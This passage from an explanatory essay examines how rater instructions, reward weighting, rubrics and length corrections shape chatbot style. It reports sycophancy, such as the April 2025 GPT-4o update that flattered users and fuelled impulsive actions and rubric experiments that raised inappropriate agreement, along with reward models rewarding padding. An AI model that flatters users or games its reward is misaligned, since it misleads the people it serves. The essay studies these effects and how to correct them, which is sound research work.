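| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |

The figures for GPT-6-sol come from a larger set of papers. Tülu 3 used the phrase no more often at the end of training than after the demonstrations. This is only weak evidence that raters don't cause the habit, because Tülu 3 learned from GPT-4o's votes, which barely favoured the phrase. A model trained on HelpSteer's human votes might behave differently. Tülu 3 also wrote only about 1,500 words per paper, so each figure is based on a handful of uses.

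Explanations for contrasts of this kind differ. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes them both to advertising copy and motivational posts in the original training text and to raters' votes. It considers the votes probably decisive but describes this as an inference, based partly on research on single words. Cybernetic Forests' *It's Not Just Data, It's Post-Training* attributes them to training on problems with checkable answers. A model solves such problems by reasoning in writing, and training reinforces the language that led to correct answers, which might include phrases for rejecting one idea and moving to another. The last stage of Tülu 3's training was of this kind and did not make "rather than" more common, but it was small by current standards.

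Telling a model to be honest can also make it use more contrasts. UltraFeedback randomly assigned models an instruction to be helpful, honest or something else before they answered. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%. These were 2023 models following an instruction, so the result doesn't show that training a model to be honest has the same effect. But it suggests that part of the habit could come from developers' goals for the model, independently of raters' taste in sentences.

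### Formatting can go either way

Training can reduce formatting, even though raters and reward models tend to favour lists and headings. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 28 formatting features, such as headings and lists, in about 8,200 words of essays, while the trained version produced five in about 9,200 words. Em dashes fell from four to none, but one of OpenAI's trained models used 14 per 1,000 words.

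The paper concludes that the effect of training depends on the developer. That is plausible, but the paper compares only one pair of Llama models on ten essay topics, and it doesn't include a base version of the OpenAI model, so it can't show how many em dashes training added. Essays also call for continuous prose, so a trained model that avoids lists in them may just be following the request more closely. The result doesn't show what the same model does when someone asks for advice.

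### Habits without human raters

Human raters may have had nothing to do with a habit that appears during preference training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines OLMo 3, an open model whose preference pairs came from other models. For 125,000 pairs, the developers used a large Qwen model's answer as the preferred one and a much smaller Qwen model's answer as the rejected one. A GPT judge chose the preferred answer in another 125,000 pairs. After preference training, OLMo 3 sycophantically agreed with users more than twice as often as before.

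Training only on the pairs from the two Qwen models led to more sycophantic agreement than training only on the GPT judge's choices. No one compared the answers in the Qwen pairs, so DPO could reinforce any trait that was more common in the large model's answers than in the small one's. If human votes had shaped the large Qwen model's style, they would have influenced OLMo 3 only indirectly.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on other models' output, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. A habit found in a new base model could therefore have begun with the raters of an earlier chatbot. Comparing that base model with its trained version would then understate the raters' influence.

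A developer that can inspect its own training can sometimes find the cause of a habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI traced this to the training for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors containing creatures. The Decoder reports in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

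The habit then spread to other personalities through a feedback loop during training. Such a loop can form when a developer reuses a model's highly rewarded answers in later training, as demonstrations or in preference pairs. The next model learns the habit from text that looks like any other good answer, even without the original reward.

Outside researchers can't inspect commercial training in this way, but they could run a controlled experiment on open models. Peng and colleagues propose starting several training runs from the same imitation model, using the same prompts and amount of data, and changing only whether the answers in the preference pairs contain "not X, but Y". If the habit grew only when chosen answers contained the pattern more often than rejected ones, the votes would be the cause.

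## What developers decide over the raters' heads

A chatbot's style always depends on developers' decisions as well as raters' votes. Developers write the instructions that raters follow and decide how much each kind of feedback counts. They also replace some votes with written criteria that an AI judge applies. After training, they can adjust the style through a settings menu or hidden instructions.

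### Instructions for raters

OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters written instructions that defined a helpful answer partly by its style. It had to use clear language, not repeat information from the question and avoid being "overly long or rambling". In borderline cases, raters had to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. This standard also influences style, since someone picturing a customer assistant will probably expect a more polite and complete reply than someone picturing a well-informed friend.

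The instructions also covered some kinds of hedging. For example, OpenAI wanted answers to the question "Why did Hillary Clinton go to jail?" to correct the false premise rather than call the matter unclear. But if a request was too confusing to follow, it wanted raters to reward an answer that asked for clarification.

In OpenAI's final tests of InstructGPT, raters had to put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness on most tasks. When OpenAI collected the votes that trained the model, it had told raters to put helpfulness first. The same person could vote differently under the two sets of instructions. Suppose one answer gives a clear plan but slightly overstates the evidence for it, while another describes the evidence accurately but is harder to act on. A rater who puts helpfulness first may well choose the clear plan, while one who puts truthfulness first should usually choose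 the accurate description.

But instructions don't fully control the result. The demonstrations that InstructGPT first learned to imitate were mostly short, and at least half of those written for customers' prompts had 39 tokens or fewer. The finished model still sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

Developers publish few of their rating instructions. The closest recent example is the first draft of OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2024 document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *Large Language Model Spec* explains that OpenAI meant the draft as guidelines for "researchers and data labelers" who create data for RLHF. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, but had based parts of it on its existing RLHF documentation. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists defaults that include expressing uncertainty and being "thorough but efficient, while respecting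 length limits".

A rater could use that last phrase to defend either necklace answer, since the long one is thorough and the short one is efficient. The rater's own taste would still decide many votes.

OpenAI also planned to explore how far models could learn directly from the document, without raters. Interconnects' *OpenAI’s Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* noted that the company doesn't normally disclose such plans.

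### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers also decide how to combine feedback from different sources. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. The signals chosen and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

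On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

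A simple example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals:

reward = w₁ × primary score + w₂ × user-feedback score

In this example, the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 above an agreeable one, and the user-feedback signal scores the agreeable answer 0.5 above the candid one. With a weight of 0.9 on the primary signal and 0.1 on user feedback, the candid answer scores 0.22 higher overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable answer scores 0.02 higher. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, this change in weights lowers the share of candid answers after training from 90% to 45%, even though the opinions behind both signals stay the same.

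The new signal also changed whose feedback counted. Raters comparing two answers follow instructions and can see an alternative, while ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually see one answer, to their own question, and have no instructions about what to reward. Users who never click have no influence on the signal. OpenAI did not say who or what supplied its primary signal, so it is unclear whether the users who click took influence from hired raters or from something else.

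OpenAI then had to weigh users' opinions of the finished model against those of its expert testers. In a small trial, users seemed to like it, and most of the company's automatic tests looked good. But some of the expert testers, who try out each model before launch, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before the user's message, to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

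The company has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even when user trials look good. In effect, it gave its staff's judgement more weight relative to users' reactions.

The thumbs data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

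### Written criteria in place of votes

When an AI judge scores answers against a rubric, its score replaces the reward model's score in training. This method doesn't require people to vote on the answers, but someone still has to write the rubric.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how much those words matter. They began with 3,602 values, such as empathy, derived from about 308,000 real conversations between people and AI. They picked 20 because they were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value from a prompt that did not mention sycophancy.

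Some of the rubrics still treated agreement with the user as part of the value. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". Under the social harmony rubric, the judge had to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

For each value, the researchers also used a second rubric that put the value's opposite first. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model, on each of the 40 rubrics for 1,000 steps, and another copy with a neutral judge. They measured how often each copy agreed with claims it should have challenged or qualified.

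| Rubric used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasises the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasises the opposite | 36.93% |

Emphasising a value rather than its opposite raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points on average. The difference was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500, so longer training might have increased it further.

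The effect is modest. The copy trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of cases, and emphasising a value added about two points to that. The 2.95-point figure is larger because it compares each value with its opposite. When the researchers tried 20 values chosen at random, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. The experiment shows that training with a well-meant rubric can make a chatbot leave out necessary corrections, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in commercial training.

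The training algorithm may help small preferences to matter. The researchers used GRPO, which has the model write several answers to the same prompt and scores them against each other:

push on an answer = (its score − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If a judge scores four answers 7.0, 7.0, 7.0 and 7.2, the best one gets a push of 1.73. It gets the same push if the scores are 4, 4, 4 and 6. So when the answers differ almost only in style, a judge's slight preference can count as much as a strong one.

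A developer who notices the rubric's line about avoiding corrections can delete it, whereas finding a similar tendency across thousands of votes takes statistical work. But the developer has to read the rubric critically to notice the line, because a word like "supportiveness" sounds harmless.

### Simulated raters

A developer can also simulate a whole rater population. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted to train AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. This takes many votes on each pair of answers, which few datasets have, so they had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cast about 110,000 votes. For each vote, the model played one of seven characters, picked at random.

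| Persona | What it adds to general quality | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Factual and Technical Specialist | Correctness and precision | 1 |
| Safety and Privacy Advocate | Safety and ethical responsibility | 1 |
| Empathetic Communicator | Tone and respectfulness | 1 |
| Concision Champion | Directness, with a penalty for needless words | 1 |
| Nuance and Depth Seeker | Depth and nuance of explanation | 1 |
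| Creative and Arts Critic | Originality, style and engagement | 1 |
| Everyday User | Whichever answer is most satisfying and clear | 4 |

By setting the weights, developers decide how much each persona's taste counts. If the weights work as sampling odds, the Everyday User casts 40% of the votes and each of the other six personas casts 10%. Suppose the Nuance and Depth Seeker always chooses the longer of two answers, the Concision Champion always chooses the shorter, the Everyday User chooses the longer 60% of the time, and the other four are evenly split. The longer answer then wins 54% of the votes. If the Concision Champion had the same weight as the Everyday User, the longer answer would win 42%.

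The wording of the personas also matters. Li and colleagues told the Everyday User to look for "a good level of detail" and mentioned detail or depth to four other personas. Together these five hold 80% of the weight. Only the Concision Champion, with 10%, had instructions to penalise unnecessary length. The simulated population may therefore prefer longer answers because of how the researchers described it, whether or not real users would.

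The method for training the judge is sound if the votes are. The judge outputs a probability p that answer B is better, and its reward is 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the vote went to B and 0 if it went to A. If 70% of the population prefers B, an output of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average and an output of 1 earns 0.70, so the judge earns the most by matching the true split. This preserves the minority's share, which an ordinary judge discards by picking a single winner. But the votes here come from the personas, so the judge learns the split among them.

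The researchers also compared their judges with people. In 900 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, human voters preferred an older version of Google's Gemma model to a newer one 43.4% of the time. The judges' closest prediction was 36.6%. The trained judges came closer to the human figure than the untrained ones, but this tests only the overall winner, not whether 10% is the right weight for people who want short answers. A developer could estimate that weight from real votes but would first have to decide which voters to use.

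### Published rules on length, layout and doubt

The Model Spec began as a draft for raters and is now a detailed public account of how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI (2025) gives reasons for both longer and shorter answers. Answers should be thorough and educational, and a user who asks for an email should get a complete one. But redundant text wastes the reader's time and costs money for companies that pay for the model by the token. OpenAI wants longer answers for complicated topics and step-by-step advice, and shorter ones for casual chat and simple factual questions.

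These rules largely match raters' votes, which also favoured longer answers more on some subjects than on others.

OpenAI prefers less formatting than many raters do. It wants models to use bold text and bullet points "judiciously" to help the reader scan an answer, and to answer questions directly instead of listing facts. In one of its examples, a user asks for the capital of France. OpenAI accepts an answer that names Paris in a single sentence and rejects one that describes France's culture and cuisine first.

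OpenAI's rules on uncertainty may conflict with raters' votes more often. A model that isn't confident enough should look for more information, hedge appropriately or explain that it can't give a confident answer. The model should also leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. When a user asks how many piano tuners there are in Chicago, OpenAI's preferred answer is "probably about 100", followed by the assumptions behind the estimate. The same estimate without the assumptions breaks the rule. Raters who can't check an answer tend to prefer one without a hedge, so a developer that wants the model to say "probably" may have to reward it deliberately.

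OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a model that defaults to objectivity, will explore a topic from any perspective and gives critical feedback where appropriate. Users can change some of these defaults more easily than others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can adapt its tone and style to hints. Someone who opens with "yooooooooo" should get a casual reply without asking for one. But a model should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, so a user who merely seems to hold a strong opinion should still get a balanced answer.

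OpenAI has since revised the document. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 version clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. The notes list no change to the rules on length or layout.

### How closely models follow the rules

A published rule changes a model only once the developer trains on it. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. It also acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the rules. A model can also, it says, follow a rule in training for the wrong reasons and then break it in a new situation.

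In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how often OpenAI's models comply with the company's Model Spec. They tested each model on 596 short conversations, each with a brief rubric for what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking graded every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median grade was 6 or 7.

| Model | Answers that complied |
|---|---|
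| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The improvement since GPT-4o is probably real, although the test used a version of the rules written after the older models were trained. The ranking among the newer models is less certain because GPT-5 Thinking, the highest scorer, was also the grader and may favour answers that resemble its own. The percentages also cover everything from safety to tone, so they don't show how often a model gets the length right. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since the test doesn't weight conversations by importance or by how common they are.

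*SpecEval* (2025) takes a similar approach to several companies' models. It had one AI model write test prompts for each statement in a company's published rules, then recorded how that company's models responded. It reports that significant gaps remain between the rules and the models' behavior, and gives the GPT-4o update as an example.

### Updates and settings

Developers keep adjusting a chatbot's style after its release, sometimes every few weeks. OpenAI's release notes for 2026 describe several such changes:

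- In February, an update to GPT-5.2 Instant made its tone more measured and put the most important information first more reliably.
- In early March, GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing".
- Later that month, an update cut down on teasers such as "If you want…" at the end of answers.
- In May, an update to GPT-5.5 Instant produced fewer answers that were too long or full of bullet points.

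OpenAI attributes the early March changes to user feedback, so users' tastes still matter, but its staff decided which complaints to act on. If raters and reward models favour lists, as most of the evidence suggests, the May update moved the default away from what raters' votes alone would produce. The March update shows that a developer can also try to correct excessive hedging and excessive firmness at the same time, which a single preference for or against hedges couldn't do.

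Changing one aspect of style, such as length, can evidently have side effects. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of answers, after its monitoring tools detected more flagged content from that version. OpenAI didn't explain the connection in its notes.

Developers can make some changes without training the model. In January 2026, OpenAI rewrote a system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. When it announced the change, it reminded users that they could choose a different base style and tone in ChatGPT's personalisation menu, and separately adjust characteristics such as warmth and emoji use.

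Settings like these let people depart from the default style, which reflects the raters' average taste. Someone who prefers plain, cool prose can get it even if most raters voted for something else. But people who don't use the settings still get the default.

Automatic personalisation reaches more people, but it risks making chatbots less candid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph description of an invented user, then a message in which that user made a doubtful claim. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points compared with the same message alone. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. Describing a different person had little effect, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the description and the message.

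This is more than twice the effect of the rubrics, although the two experiments used different models. The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the message. The researchers suggest leaving profiles out when a task calls for factual correction, which would be another decision for the developer.

### Rules or votes

OpenAI's main argument for written rules is that greater intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make. People disagree about what counts as helpful, so somebody has to choose, and publishing the choice lets others criticise it. It also lets users distinguish a mistake from a policy. If ChatGPT answers a simple factual question with four headings, anyone can check the Model Spec and see that OpenAI doesn't intend this. A chatbot trained only on votes has no such standard, because its style comes from whichever answers scored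 well.

One objection is that OpenAI's employees write the rules. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of people have contributed text, but staff from across the company give final approval. The public can comment, and OpenAI says that many changes have come from public feedback, but commenting gives a user less say than a vote that counts directly towards the reward. The company also has commercial interests. It has promised to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful time spent in the app, but users can't easily check this from the answers they get.

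Rules also leave much undecided. A rule to use lists "judiciously" doesn't determine whether a particular answer needs one. A rater can decide that by reading the answer, and may notice faults that no rule covers.

The case for deciding by vote is strongest where readers are the best judges of what they want. Length is the clearest example, because someone who wanted two sentences knows that 300 words was too many.

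Developers have the strongest case for setting rules where raters can't see the consequences of their choices. Raters who don't know the capital of Tanzania can't judge whether an answer should hedge about it, and a user who enjoys being told that their plan is brilliant may not find out until later that it wasn't.

But a rule works only if the developer trains and tests for it. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI had no launch test that tracked it and so released a sycophantic update.

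## How well the corrections work

A developer that thinks its chatbot's answers are too long can correct the rankings that compare chatbots, so that long answers no longer raise a chatbot's rank. It can also correct the reward model's scores before training on them, or abandon a single default style and score answers against what each user wants. Most of the research concerns length, and correcting rankings or scores shrinks the advantage of long answers. It is harder to establish whether the answers also get better, because that depends on how long they should have been.

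### Comparing chatbots at equal length

An arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley-Terry model to its visitors' votes, with one strength for each chatbot instead of one score for each answer. A chatbot can therefore rank highly because its answers are long and neatly formatted. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control for Chatbot Arena, the site that became LMArena. It adds the difference in style between the two answers to the formula:

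P(A chosen over B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in style)

Here σ turns any number into a probability, and γ is the weight that voters give to style. Length, lists, headers and bold text each have their own weight. LMSYS divides the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS fits the strengths and weights together to estimate how each chatbot would do if both answers had the same length and formatting.

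| What the regression includes | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

The weight on length is 0.249, which means that an answer one unit longer on LMSYS's rescaled measure wins about 56% of votes against an answer from an equally strong chatbot. The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so much of voters' apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain lists.

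After the correction, GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

Newer chatbots show the same pattern. For Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), users of the company's chat application compared answers during their conversations. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Controlling for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first.

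Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people associate the wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern. Such a factor could also explain some of the apparent effect of length. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression would then attribute part of the explanation's value to length.

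The approach is still in use. In May 2026 the site, by then renamed Arena, added terms to correct for two more biases in votes it collects during ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One bias favours the answer on the left, and the other favours chatbots from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Developers often use AlpacaEval to test each new version of a model cheaply. An AI judge compares the chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

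The regression predicts the judge's choice from the chatbot's identity, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers. The length term levels off, so each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. The researchers then set the difference in length to zero and recalculate the win rate.

Before the correction, anyone could change a model's win rate with a single instruction. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, those figures were 41.9% and 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4 that wrote short answers rose 20 places in the ranking, while several open models that had gone through preference training fell eight.

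The correction also raised the ranking's correlation with Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots, although the evidence that this improvement is more than chance is borderline (p = 0.07). The Arena ranking did not yet control for style, so it reflected voters' own tendency to favour longer answers. The closer match therefore suggests that the AI judge valued length even more than people did, not that people were wrong to value it.

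Correcting for length also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving alone those that were already good and about as long as the baseline's. These answers won only 3.7% of comparisons, but a simple version of the correction raised this to 25.9% because the regression attributed the losses to length. The researchers then added a constraint that makes the regression attribute losses to the chatbot first, which lowered the figure to 12.2%. Ordinary changes in length also still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that asking one model for longer or shorter answers moved its length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

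### Subtracting length from the score

A corrected ranking gives developers less reason to pad answers, but it doesn't change what a chatbot learns from its reward model. The simplest way to change that is to estimate how much the reward model's score rises with answer length and subtract that amount from the score.

Suppose a developer plots the scores of thousands of answers against their length and finds that the score rises by an average of 0.3 points per 100 words. The corrected score is then

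score − 0.003 × number of words

Suppose also that the reward model gives the 356-word necklace answer 2.0 points and the 53-word answer 1.4. The correction subtracts 1.07 points from the long answer and 0.16 from the short one, leaving the long answer with 0.93 and the short one with 1.24. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the long answer's predicted share of the vote falls from 65% to 42%.

The effect on the trained chatbot is much larger. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, a chatbot trained on the original scores gives the long answer 99.8% of the time, and one trained on the corrected scores gives it 4% of the time. If the developer had estimated a rise of 0.2 points per 100 words, the chatbot would give the long answer 49% of the time. A modest error in the estimate can therefore turn a chatbot that is too wordy into one that is too terse.

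Many developers skip the estimate and subtract a fixed penalty per character, such as 0.001 points. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, found that this often helps. But reward models score on different scales, so the same penalty can dominate one model's scores and hardly change another's.

A correction that assumes a straight-line relationship between length and score may also subtract the wrong amount at some lengths. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The score rose steadily with length among short answers, more slowly among medium ones and erratically among long ones.

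### Comparing answers of similar length

Huang and colleagues avoid choosing a slope. Their method compares each answer's score with what the reward model typically gives to answers of about the same length:

corrected score = score − typical score at that length

To find the typical score at each length, the method fits a line through the scores of answers of similar length, giving the closest ones the most weight. Like Fein and colleagues' correction for hedges, it works on a finished reward model without retraining it. Correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

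Across 33 reward models, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by an average of 3.11 points, compared with 2.18 for the fixed penalty. A few reward models got slightly worse.

The researchers then trained two chatbots with DPO, using scores from FsfairX (the reward model that favoured bold text) to pick the preferred answers.

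| Scores used in training | Llama 3 8B: length (characters) | Llama 3 8B: length-controlled win rate | Gemma 2 9B: length (characters) | Gemma 2 9B: length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,967 | 23.9% | 1,521 | 47.0% |
| Original | 2,404 | 41.8% | 2,365 | 62.8% |
| Fixed penalty | 1,989 | 50.0% | 1,491 | 67.5% |
| Corrected by typical score | 1,867 | 51.4% | 1,798 | 69.5% |

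Training on the original scores made Llama's answers 22% longer and Gemma's 55% longer. The correction prevented most of this growth and raised the length-controlled win rates. However, both the correction and this measure assume that length deserves no credit, so neither would detect the loss if some of the extra text was useful.

The researchers also used eight standard tests of abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, which don't have this problem. DPO on the original scores lowered Llama's average from 62.7 to 60.5 and Gemma's from 63.7 to 58.9. With corrected scores, the averages fell only to 61.9 and 60.8. Removing the reward for length therefore seems to have protected some of the models' other abilities.

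### Same content, different length

Corrections based on ordinary answers can't fully separate length from content, because longer answers usually say more. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) therefore used GPT-4o mini to rewrite answers from 50,000 preference pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. One set of rewrites changed the length but kept the content, while the other stayed roughly the same length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information. Bharadwaj and colleagues' counterexamples use a similar idea.

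When a reward model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, the researchers shortened A to B's length while keeping its meaning, then had the model compare the shortened answer with B. If B now won, they concluded that length had decided the original comparison. They made several such rewrites for each pair and classified the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed. By this standard, 47% of the pairs were biased.

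They trained the reward model on the biased pairs to prefer B to the shortened A. They also trained it to prefer original answers to same-length versions with worse content, so that it had something other than length to rely on.

The corrected reward model was much less biased but still not very good. On Arena votes in which people had chosen a clearly shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about the same as guessing. Its average on RewardBench was also close to 50%, both before and after the correction. The model was small and had learned little besides the strong bias that the researchers removed.

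Training a chatbot on the corrected scores gave more encouraging results. Its answers were 45% shorter than with the uncorrected reward model, and its length-controlled win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Its ordinary win rate rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. This smaller gain is better evidence, because the shorter answers won more often even without adjusting for length.

The preference for B over the shortened A came from a reward model, and no person checked it. A rewrite that lost a useful detail would therefore look like evidence of length bias. The researchers reduced this risk, but didn't eliminate it, by using a classifier to remove rewrites that changed the meaning and by excluding pairs with extreme differences in length.

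### Keeping a reward for length where it helps

All of these methods treat length in the same way for every question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that this is a mistake. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may welcome a long answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice probably wants a short one. Their reward model calculates

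score = quality score + weight for this prompt × length score

Training pushes the quality score to be unrelated to answer length and the length score to follow answer length closely. A third part of the model takes only the prompt as input and sets the weight.

The researchers compared this adaptive version with an ordinary reward model and two other corrections. One balances the training pairs so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones. The other, ODIN, learns separate scores for quality and length, like the adaptive version, but throws the length score away. They trained all four on WebGPT, one of the datasets that Singhal and colleagues used.

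| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when raters chose the longer answer | Errors when raters chose the shorter answer | Chatbot's average answer (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | 261 |
| Balanced pairs | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | 125 |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | 206 |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | 228 |

Balancing the pairs and discarding the length score both fixed many errors on pairs where raters wanted the shorter answer, but introduced even more errors on pairs where they wanted the longer one. The adaptive version lost less accuracy. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, its chatbot beat the ordinary chatbot 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time. ODIN's chatbot won 28% and lost 31%.

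The improvement in accuracy did not carry over to the two other base models the researchers tried. With Llama 3 8B, for example, the adaptive version was right 63.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for the ordinary version. It still beat the other corrections.

The table also can't show that the model identifies which questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the rater had chosen the longer answer, not by the content of the question, so the same question could fall into either group. A smaller test on four Reddit communities, including ones on baking and legal advice, comes closer to showing this. The effect of length on the adaptive model's choices varied between communities in a way that more closely matched its effect on people's votes.

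### Who decides the right length

Anyone who removes the effect of length from a score needs some view of how long an answer should be. Length-controlled AlpacaEval uses the length of the baseline model's answers. Huang and colleagues explicitly assume that, on average, the true quality of answers doesn't depend on their length. If longer answers are better on average, their method removes credit for some of that quality along with the bias.

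Suppose someone asks how to repair a punctured bicycle tyre. One answer gives every step in 300 words, while another takes 50 words but leaves out checking the tyre for the thorn that caused the puncture. The reward model scores the full answer 0.7 points higher, entirely because of the missing step. With the slope from the necklace example, the correction subtracts 0.75 points more from the full answer than from the short one. The short answer then scores 0.05 points higher, even though it leads to a second puncture.

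Zhao and colleagues measured this trade-off across a whole dataset, using votes from Anthropic's helpfulness data. Their correction raised the reward model's accuracy from 58.7% to 67.4% where raters had chosen the shorter answer, but lowered it from 80.1% to 71.2% where they had chosen the longer one. Overall accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.0%. The votes don't record why raters chose longer answers. If they did so because those answers contained more, the lower accuracy is a loss, but if they mistook length for quality, a reward model that disagrees with them more often may be an improvement.

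One reply is that leaving the scores alone isn't neutral either, because it keeps both the raters' taste for length and whatever the reward model adds to it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models favour padded answers much more often than people do, so at least some correction seems justified.

That argument doesn't justify removing the whole effect of length, however. Huang and colleagues include a constant that controls how much of the estimated bias to subtract. The developer still has to choose its value, but could use human judgments of padded and condensed answers to do so, increasing the correction until the reward model favoured padding about as often as people do.

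Kim and colleagues' approach differs by penalising extra words only when the content stays the same. It should therefore not penalise the bicycle answer, whose extra words contain an extra step. The approach still assumes that the shorter of two equally informative answers is at least as good. People mostly agreed when Bharadwaj and colleagues gave them such pairs, but a beginner may benefit from reading the same point twice.

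Bu and colleagues vary how much length counts depending on the question. This accounts for the difference between a question about garlic and a request for an explanation for a five-year-old, but not for two people who ask the same question and want different amounts of detail. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length, so a test should state the required length. A chatbot could likewise follow a length the user states.

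### Scoring answers against a style profile

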